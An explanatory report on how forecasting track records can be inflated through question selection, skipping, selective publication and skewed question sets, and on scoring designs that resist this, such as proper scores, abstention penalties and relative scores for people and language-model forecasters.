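# How forecasting track records are inflated, and which scoring designs resist it

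## What a forecasting track record measures and what it leaves open

A forecasting track record is the scored history of a person's or a machine's probability forecasts on questions whose answers are now known. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, a formula later turns that forecast and the outcome into a number. People usually use "track record" to mean the average of many such numbers. The practice comes from meteorology. People had argued for more than half a century about how to grade weather forecasts when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed what is now called the Brier score. Forecasting websites such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open now score the public's forecasts on politics and technology, and researchers score language models in much the same way.

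People increasingly treat a good forecasting record as a reason to believe someone. Nobody can have a record on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people), because it is a one-time event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, therefore proposes tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, so that decision-makers could give more weight to the longer-range views of whoever did well. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, claims that nobody can trust, license or sell an agent whose record outsiders cannot verify.

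Suppose someone must decide how far to trust an adviser about the next few years of AI, and the adviser has a good average score on two hundred settled questions. Some of these questions concern AI directly, such as whether any model will pass a given benchmark score by a given date. Sarma and colleagues think skill on such questions may not carry over to vaguer and more distant ones. They cite an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt on forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters (people with outstanding past records) underestimated progress by the widest margin of any group. The superforecasters' skill did not carry over even to other short-term questions.

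The average may also be a poor measure of skill even on the two hundred questions, because of how the scores work.

### From a question to a score

A forecasting question has a deadline and rules, written in advance, for deciding whether the answer is Yes or No. Applying those rules is called resolving the question, and a mistake at this step can change a forecaster's score. In an AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast how far AI would get by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts with the results. Epoch AI first gave the best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, as 66.3%, and later corrected it to 72.6%. The correction would have changed the answer from No to Yes on a question asking whether the score would exceed 70%. Automated resolution is also imperfect. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and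 Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe a system of web-searching language models that writes questions and later resolves them, and they estimate that it resolves about 95% correctly.

The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 for Yes and 0 for No. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. A forecast of 60% on a question that resolves Yes scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. The same forecast scores ln 0.6 = −0.51, and a perfect forecast scores 0. Brier himself added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice those defined here. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) puts a minus sign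 before the logarithm, so its log scores are better when lower.

Three Yes/No questions from the AI Digest survey serve as a small example of a track record. Each was about whether the risk rating OpenAI gives its own models would rise in one area. All three resolved Yes.

| Area of risk | Median forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | 0.160 | −0.51 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | 0.490 | −1.20 |
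| Model autonomy | 65% | 0.123 | −0.43 |
| Average of the three | | 0.258 | −0.72 |
| Someone who says 50% every time | 50% | 0.250 | −0.69 |

On either score, the median respondent did slightly worse than someone who answered 50% to all three questions, though three questions show very little about anyone's forecasting ability. The survey also had a fourth question of this kind, on persuasion, where the median was 40%. It was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category. A No would have brought the four-question Brier average to 0.233 and a Yes to 0.283, so the missing answer would have decided whether the median respondent beat the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% every time.

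### Why the honest probability has the best expected score

Brier worried that forecasters would study the grading system instead of the weather. A badly chosen score encourages this. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives a reasonable-looking example, a score equal to the probability that the forecaster assigned to the actual outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, the honest forecast of about 17% earns 0.72 on average, while a forecast of 5%, which the forecaster knows to be wrong, earns 0.80.

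A proper scoring rule removes that temptation: forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Under the log score the honest 17% averages −0.45 and the dishonest 5% averages −0.54. The Brier score is proper too, and the proof takes one line. Let q be the true chance of Yes and p the probability the forecaster reports. With chance q the score is (1 − p)², and with chance 1 − q it is p². So the expected score is

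q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = **q(1 − q) + (p − q)²**

The forecaster controls only p, and (p − q)² is smallest, at zero, when p = q. Forecasters don't know q, but the same algebra shows that reporting their own belief minimizes the score they expect. If they believe 80%, their expected score is 0.16 for reporting 80%, 0.17 for 90% and 0.196 for 99%.

The ten rain forecasts listed in Brier's paper provide a check on the formula. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions. On the 0-to-1 scale, a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21, which is 0.3 × 0.7. One who said 20% every time would have scored 0.22, which is higher by (0.2 − 0.3)², or 0.01. The forecaster Brier graded, who could to some extent tell wet days from dry ones, scored 0.095.

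The quantity q(1 − q) depends only on the question, so no forecaster can change it. It is 0.25 when the true chance is 50% and 0.0475 when the true chance is 95%. Someone who knows the exact chances but answers only even-odds questions will average 0.25. Someone who says 75% whenever the true chance is 95%, a gross error, will average 0.0475 + 0.04 = 0.0875 and look far better.

Bosse and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.134 for the model Gemini 3 Pro on their 1,499 questions. Taken alone, that figure fits a forecaster who correctly gave every event a 16% chance. A forecaster who said 65% for events that each had a 95% chance would be expected to score about the same. Comparing Gemini 3 Pro's score with those reported for GPT-5 (0.149) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.179) is much more informative, because the models faced the same questions and q(1 − q) was the same for all of them.

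The log score has the same structure. Waghmare and Ziegel show that the expected value of any proper score splits into an entropy, which depends only on the true chances, and a divergence, which measures how far the report is from them. A forecaster who reports the true chance can expect a log score of −0.69 on an even-odds question and −0.20 on a 95% one.

Some scoring rules are proper only in a weaker sense, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains. One example is counting how often the forecaster was on the right side of 50%. Honest forecasts never lower the expected score under that rule, but they don't improve it much either, since 51% and 99% get the same score. The Brier and log scores are strictly proper, meaning that only the honest forecast gives the best expected score. Strictly proper scores can still disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better,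 even with unlimited data, partly because the log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If an event doesn't happen, having forecast 99.9% instead of 99% adds 2.3 to the log penalty and 0.018 to the Brier penalty.

### Absolute and relative scores

Brier and log scores are absolute, meaning they depend only on the forecast and the outcome. Many platforms rescale them so that zero is a meaningful reference point. The Metaculus baseline score rescales the log score so that a forecast of 50% earns 0 and a perfect one earns +100. The formula is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to what happened. A forecast of 80% earns +68 if right and −132 if wrong. A forecaster who believes the probability is 80% has an expected score of +28 for reporting 80%, +21 for reporting 90% and −34 for reporting 99%. By November 2023 the average baseline score on all resolved Yes/No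 questions at Metaculus was +13.

A relative score compares a forecaster with others on the same question. In this report a positive score means the forecaster did better than the comparison, though some platforms use the opposite sign. The comparison may be with each of the other forecasters or with the crowd forecast, which is either the combined forecast of many people or the price in a prediction market. The Metaculus peer score compares a forecaster with each of the others. It is the average difference between the forecaster's log score and everyone else's, times 100. Say three people forecast 60%, 80% and 90% on a question that resolves Yes. Their log scores are −0.51, −0.22 and −0.11, and their peer scores are −35, +8.5 and +26. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, apart from rounding.

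Forecasters cannot change other people's scores by changing their own report, so subtracting those scores leaves the rule proper. It also removes the effect of the question's difficulty. If the crowd says c, the forecaster's expected advantage in Brier score is (c − q)² − (p − q)², because the q(1 − q) term cancels. But the score now depends on how good the other forecasters are. The person who said 80% earned +8.5 against rivals at 60% and 90%, but would have earned −12 against two rivals at 90% with the same outcome. A relative score should therefore be reported with a note on who the other forecasters were.

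### What a proper score leaves to the forecaster

A proper scoring rule encourages a forecaster to report honestly on one question at one moment. Brier thought his score could not influence forecasters in any undesirable way, and in his setting this was nearly true. His colleagues at the U.S. Weather Bureau tried it on rain forecasts for successive six-hour periods. The forecasters did not choose their questions or when to answer them, had no crowd of thousands to imitate and, as far as the paper shows, were not competing for a prize.

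An adviser on AI progress, whether a person or a program, usually works under looser conditions. The adviser can skip questions that look close to 50-50, wait until the last week, when most answers are nearly clear, or copy the crowd forecast. Where only the top few places count, exaggerating can also work better than honesty, because a 99% forecast that proves right beats every more cautious one. An adviser can use all of these tactics except the last while reporting every probability honestly.

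Sempere and Lawsen (2021) make the same distinction in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, which examines Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and Metaculus. In one group of problems, forecasters still report what they believe, but the platform gets less useful information than its operators wanted. In the other, forecasters stop reporting what they believe. A proper score does nothing about the first group, and it prevents the second only if forecasters care about the score itself rather than a rank, title or payment that depends on it.

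This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about British monetary policy. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* quotes the best-known wording, by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A track record is a good measure of judgment only until people rely on it, as they do when they choose advisers by their records.

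None of this requires anyone to cheat. *Unconscious Economics* (Lagerros, 2019) distinguishes three ways in which incentives change behaviour, and all of them apply to forecasters. Some forecasters respond to incentives deliberately, often with good reason. Philip Tetlock, who ran the best-known forecasting tournaments, advises forecasters to concentrate on questions where hard work is likely to help. This is sensible for someone with limited time, and it also improves their average score.

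Selecting forecasters by score can favor those who prefer near-certain questions, even if no one changes their behavior. If ten of a hundred equally skilled advisers happen to enjoy such questions, a client who hires from the top of the score table will hire mostly from those ten and mistake their preference for skill. Good Judgment also selects from the top of a ranking, drawing its superforecasters from the top 2% of forecasters on its public site.

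The remaining route is learning from feedback, in which forecasters do more of whatever scored well without any theory of why it did. Sempere and Lawsen found a possible trace of this on Good Judgment Open, in a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by a certain date. The early crowd forecasts were too high, and a flaw in the site's scoring rewarded forecasting too high, though Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anyone did it consciously. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one question and crowds can forecast too high for other reasons. Lagerros suspects that selection and unconscious learning matter more than deliberate choice, but supports this with examples rather than data.

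If that is right, an adviser's good character is only modest reassurance about the record. Character hardly matters for a language model trained with forecast scores as the reward, because the training adjusts the model to score higher.

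## Choosing which questions to answer, and what a skipped question should score

An easy set of questions makes a record look good with no help from the forecaster. In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the U.S. Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in tornado forecasting. For three months he had issued forecasts twice a day for each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Each one came down to "tornado" or "no tornado", usually for the next eight hours. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled them:

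| | Tornado came | No tornado came | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's 1884 tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that someone who said "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. He objected that Finley had treated the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult, although tornadoes are very rare. Some districts scored 100% for all three months, according to CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research center. Anyone can get that score by always saying "no tornado" in a district that has none.

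Switching to the Brier score does not fix the problem. If "tornado" counts as 100% and "no tornado" as 0%, Finley averages 0.034 and someone who always says no averages 0.018 (lower is better). Yet Finley's forecasts were informative, since tornadoes followed 28% of his warnings and only 0.9% of his other forecasts. If he had given those two percentages instead of yes and no, he would have averaged 0.015 and beaten the person who always says no, though he could not have known the percentages in advance.

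Finley had to make a forecast for every district. If he had been able to skip districts and had left out the 100 cases where he expected a tornado, he would have been right 2,680 times out of 2,703, or 99.1%. His record would have looked better, but he would not have issued the 28 tornado warnings that were correct.

### When answering makes the average worse

Most forecasters today can skip questions, and a simple average of their scores covers only the questions they answered. Sempere and Lawsen prove two results about the consequences.

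Suppose a forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.09 and knows the true chance q that a new question will resolve Yes. Reporting q gives the best possible expected score, q(1 − q). This equals 0.09 at q = 10% and q = 90%, and is higher everywhere in between. So answering any question with a true chance between 10% and 90% worsens the forecaster's average in expectation, even with the best possible forecast. For example, after 100 questions averaging 0.09, forecasting 50% on a question with a true chance of 50% raises the expected average to 0.0916.

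A forecast close enough to the middle worsens the average whatever the answer turns out to be. A forecast of 40%, for example, scores 0.16 if the answer is No and 0.36 if it is Yes, and both are worse than the current average of 0.09. The best score a forecast of p can get is the smaller of p² and (1 − p)². Since 0.09 is 0.3², every forecast between 30% and 70% is certain to worsen the average.

Forecasts between 10% and 30% can be misleading. A calibrated forecast of 20% gets a Brier score of 0.04 four times in five and 0.64 the fifth time, so its expected score is 0.16. If a forecaster's average is between 0.04 and 0.16, answering such a question will usually improve the average but worsen it in expectation.

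The band also widens as the average improves. Suppose a forecaster knows every true chance exactly and faces questions whose chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The forecaster answers everything in the first season, then in each later season skips any question expected to worsen the previous season's average.

| Season | Skips true chances between | Share answered | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
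| 1 | (skips nothing) | 100% | 0.167 |
| 2 | 21% and 79% | 42% | 0.091 |
| 3 | 10% and 90% | 20% | 0.047 |
| 4 | 5% and 95% | 10% | 0.024 |

The average falls to a seventh of its original value, even though the forecaster knows exactly as much in season 4 as in season 1. Someone who sees only the last column would conclude that the forecaster was improving fast.

### Accuracy from choice alone

The forecaster in that table knew the true chances. The theory of selective prediction shows that even a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can achieve a small error, given enough freedom to choose when to predict. *Online Prediction with Limited Selectivity* (2025) credits the problem to Drucker, who introduced it as a "density prediction game". Qiao and Valiant (2019) give the simplest account in *A Theory of Selective Prediction*.

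Before the game starts, an opponent writes down a long sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, in any pattern. The forecaster sees the numbers one at a time and must, once, predict the average of the next few. The forecaster chooses when to predict and how many numbers the prediction covers.

Drucker's method needs no knowledge of the sequence. Suppose the sequence has 1,024 numbers, or 2 to the power 10. The forecaster randomly picks one of the ten block sizes 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024, cuts the sequence into blocks of that size, and randomly picks one block. After watching the first half of the block, the forecaster predicts that the second half will have the same average. For a sequence of length 2 to the power k, the expected squared error is at most 1/k, or 0.1 in this example.

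It works because no sequence can be erratic at every scale at once. Coin flips are unpredictable one by one, but their average over 500 flips hardly moves. The proof makes this exact by cutting the sequence in two. Let μ be the average of the whole sequence and μ₁ and μ₂ the averages of its halves, and suppose we already know that the error on a half is at most 4μ₁(1 − μ₁)/(k − 1), and likewise for μ₂. With chance 1/k the method picks the largest block and has error (μ₁ − μ₂)². Otherwise it plays the same game inside one of the halves. The expected error is then at most

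(1/k) × [(μ₁ − μ₂)² + 2μ₁(1 − μ₁) + 2μ₂(1 − μ₂)] = 4μ(1 − μ)/k

because μ₁ + μ₂ = 2μ. That is never more than 1/k.

The guarantee depends on the forecaster's freedom to choose when to predict and how long a window to predict. If the forecaster always predicts at the same moment, always uses the same window length, or must predict everything that remains, the opponent can write a sequence of any length on which the expected squared error is at least 1/64. Even when the forecaster can choose freely, Qiao and Valiant prove that no method can shrink the error faster than in proportion to 1/k for sequences of length 2 to the power k. The guarantee drops below 1/64 only for sequences longer than 2 to the power 64.

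Nobody will inflate a Metaculus record with this method, since it concerns averages of long sequences, not single Yes/No questions. But it does mean that if an adviser chose when to forecast and for what period, a small error is not in itself a sign that the adviser understands anything.

### What forecasters do when they can choose

So forecasters have an incentive to skip questions, but it is less clear how much they act on it. *An IRT forecasting model* borrows a technique from exam marking to estimate forecasters' skill and the questions' difficulty together. It assumes, plausibly, that people pick questions that look easy or are in fields they think they know, and that this usually leads to an overestimate of their expertise.

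*A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, 2017), the most direct study of question selection, examined whether good and bad forecasters choose questions differently. It extended a statistical model that estimates skill from people's forecasts to also use data on which questions each person chose. Good forecasters tended to choose more questions than bad ones, and the choices gave information about skill that the forecasts alone did not. If good forecasters answer more questions, they probably also take on more of the hard ones, and a plain average then makes weaker forecasters look better by comparison.

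In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) list which questions forecasters answer and skip among the signals a tournament organizer could use to find talent. The signal would probably weaken once forecasters knew about it, because they could easily answer more questions.

Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Choice Restriction on Accuracy and User Experience*, ran experiments on letting forecasters choose their questions. They recruited novices online, paid them $8 each, and offered the most accurate 10% a share of $500. In the first study, 307 people ranked 25 questions on economics, politics and conflict by how much they wanted to forecast them, and each person received their top three. Half were told they had received their top choices, and the other half were told the questions had been assigned at random. The two groups' Brier scores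 differed by a negligible 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.64).

That study tested only the effect of believing one has a choice. The second study, with 270 other people, varied the choice itself. Each person had to pick and forecast three questions from a random menu of 3, 5, 10, 15 or all 25. People with larger menus felt that they knew more about their topics, but menu size made no detectable difference to accuracy (p = 0.71).

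The Brier score in these studies did not adjust for difficulty, so the second result also means that people choosing from 25 questions did not manage to pick noticeably easier ones, even with a bonus at stake. Widmer and colleagues suspect that novices cannot tell which questions they will do well on. They also warn that their studies could have missed small effects, and that an hour online is very different from a tournament lasting months. The result is not good evidence about experienced forecasters, who have had hundreds of scored questions from which to learn what an easy one looks like. It is also not good evidence about language models, whose inner workings carry some information about whether their answers are right, according to research cited in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025).

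### When someone else picks the questions

The forecaster may be entirely innocent and the record still be selective, because someone else wrote the questions or decided which results to show.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give an example with 100 questions. Fifty are coin flips, with a 50% chance of Yes, and fifty concern rare events with a 5% chance. Forecaster A predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin flips. A scores 0 on the rare events and 0.25 on the coin flips, for an average of 0.125. Forecaster B knows only that the rare events happen 5% of the time and scores 0.0475 on them, but has some insight into the coin flips and scores 0.15 there. B wins with a lower average of about 0.1, even though A's ability to foresee every rare event would be remarkable.

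The question writer determined that result by choosing the mix of questions. With 95 rare events and 5 coin flips, A averages 0.013 and B 0.053. The ranking reverses when about 68% of the questions are about rare events, even if neither forecaster does anything differently.

A question writer can also make all forecasters look better by asking mostly about rare events. Someone who knows only the base rates averages 0.149 on the even mix and 0.068 if nine questions in ten are about rare events. A company that sells forecasts and writes its own test questions could get the second score without lying.

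Question sets are often skewed because of where the questions come from. On ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, Paleka and colleagues classify 3,353 of 6,402 questions as security and defense. Almost all of those come from a single database of armed conflicts and follow a few templates. Polymarket, a prediction market, leans toward cryptocurrency prices and sports. A high score on either may mostly reflect performance on one narrow kind of question.

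Restricting a record to settled questions can select for certain answers. The question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can be settled by early 2024 only if the answer is Yes, because a No can't be confirmed until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known test set had settled early in this way. A forecaster who knows how the set was put together can answer them without forecasting. Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related flaw, because the news mostly covers things that happened. On one set of this kind, even weak classifiers got over 80% right.

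Publishers can also inflate a track record by deleting bad forecasts. Suppose an adviser says 70% on 100 questions and is perfectly calibrated, so that 70 of them come true. The 70 hits score 0.09 each and the 30 misses score 0.49 each, for an average of 0.21. If the publisher drops half of the misses, the average improves to 0.16. Events forecast at 70% now appear to come true 82% of the time, which most readers would take for underconfidence. The only real protection is a list of questions that someone other than the adviser fixed before the outcomes were known.

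### What to enter for a blank

Even with a fixed list, the scorekeeper has to decide how to score the questions a forecaster skipped. On an absolute score such as Brier, every treatment amounts to assigning some score s to a blank. An honest forecaster who believes the chance is p expects to score p(1 − p) by answering, so answering improves the expected result when p(1 − p) is less than s. Leaving blanks out of the average sets s equal to the forecaster's own average, so the range of questions worth skipping differed in every season of the earlier table.

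| What the scorekeeper does with a blank | When answering pays | Behavior it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out of the average | When the expected score beats one's own average | Picking near-certain questions |
| Fills in 50% (Brier 0.25) | Whenever one's belief is not exactly 50% | Answering everything, the easy questions above all |
| Charges the maximum error (Brier 1) | Always | Entering some number everywhere, even an empty 50% |
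| Fills in the crowd forecast | Whenever one disagrees with the crowd | Correcting the crowd, or leaning on it |
| Counts it as zero in a sum of relative scores | Whenever one disagrees with the crowd | Correcting the crowd on as many questions as possible |
| Allows no blanks | Not a choice | Trying every question, or leaving |

Scoring a skipped question as a 50% forecast still favors easy questions, though less than leaving it out of the average does. Compared with forecasting the true probability, skipping a question with a 5% chance adds 0.2025 to the expected Brier score for that question, while skipping one with a 45% chance adds 0.0025. A forecaster short of time will therefore answer the easy questions first, but skipping the hard ones no longer improves the average.

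Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, propose assigning the maximum error for every day without a forecast, so that people forecast early. An uninformed 50% scores 0.25 and a blank scores 1, so the sensible strategy is to enter 50% on every question the day it opens. Readers of the record then cannot tell a considered 50% from a placeholder.

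Filling in the crowd forecast for skipped questions makes skipping safe, perhaps too safe. Suppose the crowd averages 0.12 on 200 questions, and a forecaster answers only ten of them and averages a poor 0.20. With the crowd's forecasts filled in for the rest, the forecaster's average is 0.124, which is a good score even though 95% of the forecasts behind it are the crowd's.

Requiring an answer to every question stops forecasters from choosing which ones to answer. Experiments by Widmer and colleagues suggest that assigning questions does not make novices less accurate, at least over an hour. Volunteers in a long tournament might quit, though. This is much less of a concern for a paid adviser, and hardly one for a program that can answer two hundred questions in an afternoon.

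### Sums and averages of relative scores

A relative score corrects for easy questions by subtracting the crowd's score on each question. But averaging relative scores over only the questions a forecaster answered brings back the incentive to skip.

Suppose the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows for certain that the event will not happen. The forecaster says 0% and scores 0, while the crowd scores 0.0025, so the forecaster's advantage is +0.0025, the most any forecast could have earned. Suppose also that the forecaster had already answered 100 questions with an average advantage of +0.05, roughly what Sempere and Lawsen observe among good forecasters. The sum of advantages rises from 5 to 5.0025, but the perfect answer lowers the average from 0.05 to 0.0495 because the crowd was already nearly right.

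An honest forecaster who knows the true chance q has an expected advantage of (c − q)² over a crowd at c. If the forecaster's average advantage is already +0.05, answering a question is expected to lower that average unless the crowd is wrong by more than about 22 percentage points, so it is best to skip the rest. If advantages are summed instead of averaged, any question where the forecaster disagrees with the crowd is worth answering.

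Sempere and Lawsen accept that the problem disappears when scores are summed, as they were on CSET-Foretell, one of the platforms they examined. A developer at Cultivate Labs, which built the software for CSET-Foretell and Good Judgment Open, emphasized this in a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum. Posting as BenRoesch, the developer argued that a relative score gives people a reason to forecast exactly where they think they can improve the crowd forecast, "which is exactly what we want". Nobody needs to be forced to answer every question, since skipping one gives no score, which is in effect the median forecaster's score.

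According to Schuler and colleagues, Cultivate calculates its score by taking the daily gap between a forecaster's Brier score and the median forecaster's, adding up the gaps for the days when the forecaster had an active forecast, and dividing by the number of days the question was open. Days without a forecast count as zero. This removes the incentive to skip questions as long as the platform, and anyone who later quotes the record, adds up the scores across questions. If someone instead divides the total by the number of questions answered to get an average edge per question, the incentive returns.

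In a later comment, BenRoesch conceded that there are edge cases around question selection, but said that getting people to forecast at all had been a much bigger problem. I find this explanation credible, because a platform whose product is the crowd forecast loses out when a forecaster is missing, while one who is picky about questions does little harm. But pickiness does matter to a client who wants to know how good one adviser is, and who never sees the crowd forecast that the adviser helped to improve.

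A weakness of sums is that they reward volume. Someone with an advantage of +0.05 on each of 40 questions totals 2.0, but someone with +0.005 on each of 500 questions totals 2.5 and ranks higher, despite having a tenth of the advantage per question. Sums can also tempt people to enter the crowd's own number on every question. Dividing the sum by the number of questions asked, rather than the number answered, keeps the ranking the same and gives a figure per question that nobody can raise by skipping. This figure equals the crowd's average score minus the crowd-filled average. The person who answered ten questions out of 200 gets −0.004, slightly worse than the crowd.

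### Setting a price for "I don't know"

All these treatments try to neutralize or discourage blanks, but a client may want advisers to leave some questions blank. A forecast of 50% can mean that the adviser has studied the question and found it balanced, or that the adviser has no idea. If advisers leave a question blank when they have no idea, the client can tell the two cases apart.

Benchmarks rarely reward language models for answering "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining, while the tenth gives partial credit. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing never scores worse than abstaining. They argue that this is a large part of why models state falsehoods confidently. To fix this, they propose stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions.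 A correct answer would then earn 1 point, a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" would earn 0.

The threshold follows in two lines. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, that is, when p > t. So the model should answer only if it is more than t confident. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.) *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* (2026) uses the same rule in another form, in which a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and an abstention earns 0. This is the first version multiplied by 1 − t, and the threshold does not move.

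Some exams have long used penalties of this kind. Kalai and colleagues also insist that the target appear in the question, which makes it possible for one model to be best at every target. If the target is hidden, a cautious model and a bold one are each right for some penalty, so ranking them means little.

The same idea works for probability forecasts if a skipped question scores s = t(1 − t). Answering then improves an adviser's expected score only when the adviser is more than t confident in one outcome. A client who wants to hear only 90% judgments announces that a blank scores 0.09. The adviser should then skip everything between 10% and 90%, just like the forecaster with an average of 0.09 whom Sempere and Lawsen describe. Here, though, the client chooses the band, which is the same for every adviser and doesn't change when an adviser's average improves. Answered questions get the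 ordinary Brier score, so honest probabilities are still the best ones to give.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* points out that the rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model can accurately estimate its own chance of being right. At a target of 90%, a model that is right 80% of the time and cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones would lose an average of one point per answer (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), so it scores best by refusing every question.

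Kalai and colleagues suggest checking for self-knowledge by comparing accuracy and error rates at different targets. A client could ask an adviser the same questions at targets of 50%, 75% and 90%. Answers given at the 90% target should be right more than 90% of the time, and there should normally be fewer of them than at the lower targets. An adviser who gives the same answers at all three is either extremely well informed or ignoring the target.

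Any record that permits abstention should report coverage, the share of questions answered, next to the score. If each skipped question scores 0.09, an adviser who skips all 200 questions gets 0.09, which looks respectable. Coverage should also be split by topic, because an adviser who answers 180 of 200 questions has 90% coverage but may have skipped every question about AI. If two advisers skipped different questions, judging which one is better also requires an estimate of how hard each question was.

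## Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

When two advisers have chosen their own questions, much of the gap between their average scores comes from the questions. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variation in seven language models' Brier scores to which question a model was answering and 0.5% to which model it was. Seven similar models are an extreme case, and human advisers probably differ more. But in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Kevin Murphy (2026) also attributes 62% of the variation among AI forecasting agents to question difficulty.

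An example with three forecasters and two questions, both of which resolved Yes, shows how the methods for correcting this problem work and how they can give different results.

| | Hard question | Easy question | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60%, scores 0.16 | no forecast | 0.160 |
| B | 50%, scores 0.25 | 80%, scores 0.04 | 0.145 |
| C | no forecast | 90%, scores 0.01 | 0.010 |

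The plain average puts A last, although A beat B on the only question they both answered. A and C have no question in common, so any comparison between them has to rely on how each did against B.

### Standardized scores and relative scores

The simplest correction standardizes each score within its question:

z = (forecaster's score − average score on the question) / standard deviation of the scores on the question

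On the hard question, the average is 0.205 and the standard deviation is 0.045, so A gets −1 and B gets +1. On the easy question, the average is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.015, so C gets −1 and B gets +1. A and C tie. Two forecasters on a question always get −1 and +1, so the method needs more forecasters per question. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) standardizes Brier scores in this way because the people it ranks could choose their own questions. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) uses the same method on 398 questions to compare groups of forecasters who had different tools.

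Dividing by the standard deviation makes the score improper. Suppose half of a large crowd forecasts 5% and half forecasts 15%. If the event doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.0025 and 0.0225, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If it does happen, their scores are 0.9025 and 0.7225, with a standard deviation of 0.09. The formula therefore magnifies errors nine times more if the event doesn't happen, and a forecaster who believes the chance is 30% gets the best expected z-score by reporting about 4.5%.

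Relative scores avoid this by subtracting without dividing. If B stands in for the crowd, A's relative score is 0.25 − 0.16 = +0.09 and C's is 0.04 − 0.01 = +0.03, so A now ranks ahead of C. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which evaluates AI forecasting systems, subtracts the average Brier score of all systems on each question. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the score of a "local crowd", the median of the last 11 forecasts other people made before the one it is grading.

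These scores still depend on how well the crowd forecasts. If A's questions came from a site with four regular users and C's from a busy prediction market, part of A's +0.09 may reflect how poorly those four users forecast.

### Comparing pairs on the questions they share

When two forecasters have answered some of the same questions, they can be compared on those alone. Kevin Murphy's paper compares Murphy's own forecasting agent with Grok 4.20, an agent from xAI, on the Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score on which higher is better. Grok entered only the first of two batches of questions and scored 70.5. Murphy's agent scored 71.9 on that batch, a gap of 1.4 points that chance could easily produce (p = 0.51). The first batch was harder, and Murphy's agent scored 73.3 across both, so using its overall score would double the gap to 2.8 points.

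Shared questions also reduce the role of luck. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives a useful bound. If two people forecast p₁ and p₂ on the same question and the outcome is o, the difference between their Brier scores is

(p₁ − o)² − (p₂ − o)² = (p₁ − p₂)(p₁ + p₂ − 2o)

The only random part is −2o(p₁ − p₂), and its standard deviation is at most |p₁ − p₂|, because the standard deviation of a Yes/No outcome is at most one half. Over N independent questions, the gap between the two average scores therefore has a standard deviation of at most δ/√N, where δ is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the two sets of forecasts. If two forecasters typically differ by 0.1 over 100 questions, the standard deviation is at most 0.01, so a gap of more than 0.02 is good evidence of a real difference.

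A gap of 0.03 between two forecasters' average Brier scores shows very little if they answered different questions. For example, two equally good forecasters might each answer 100 questions, correctly giving a 20% chance every time. Each question scores 0.04 or 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.24. If the two sets of questions are different, the standard deviation of the gap between their averages is 0.24 × √2 / 10, or 0.034, so gaps of 0.03 are common even when skill is identical.

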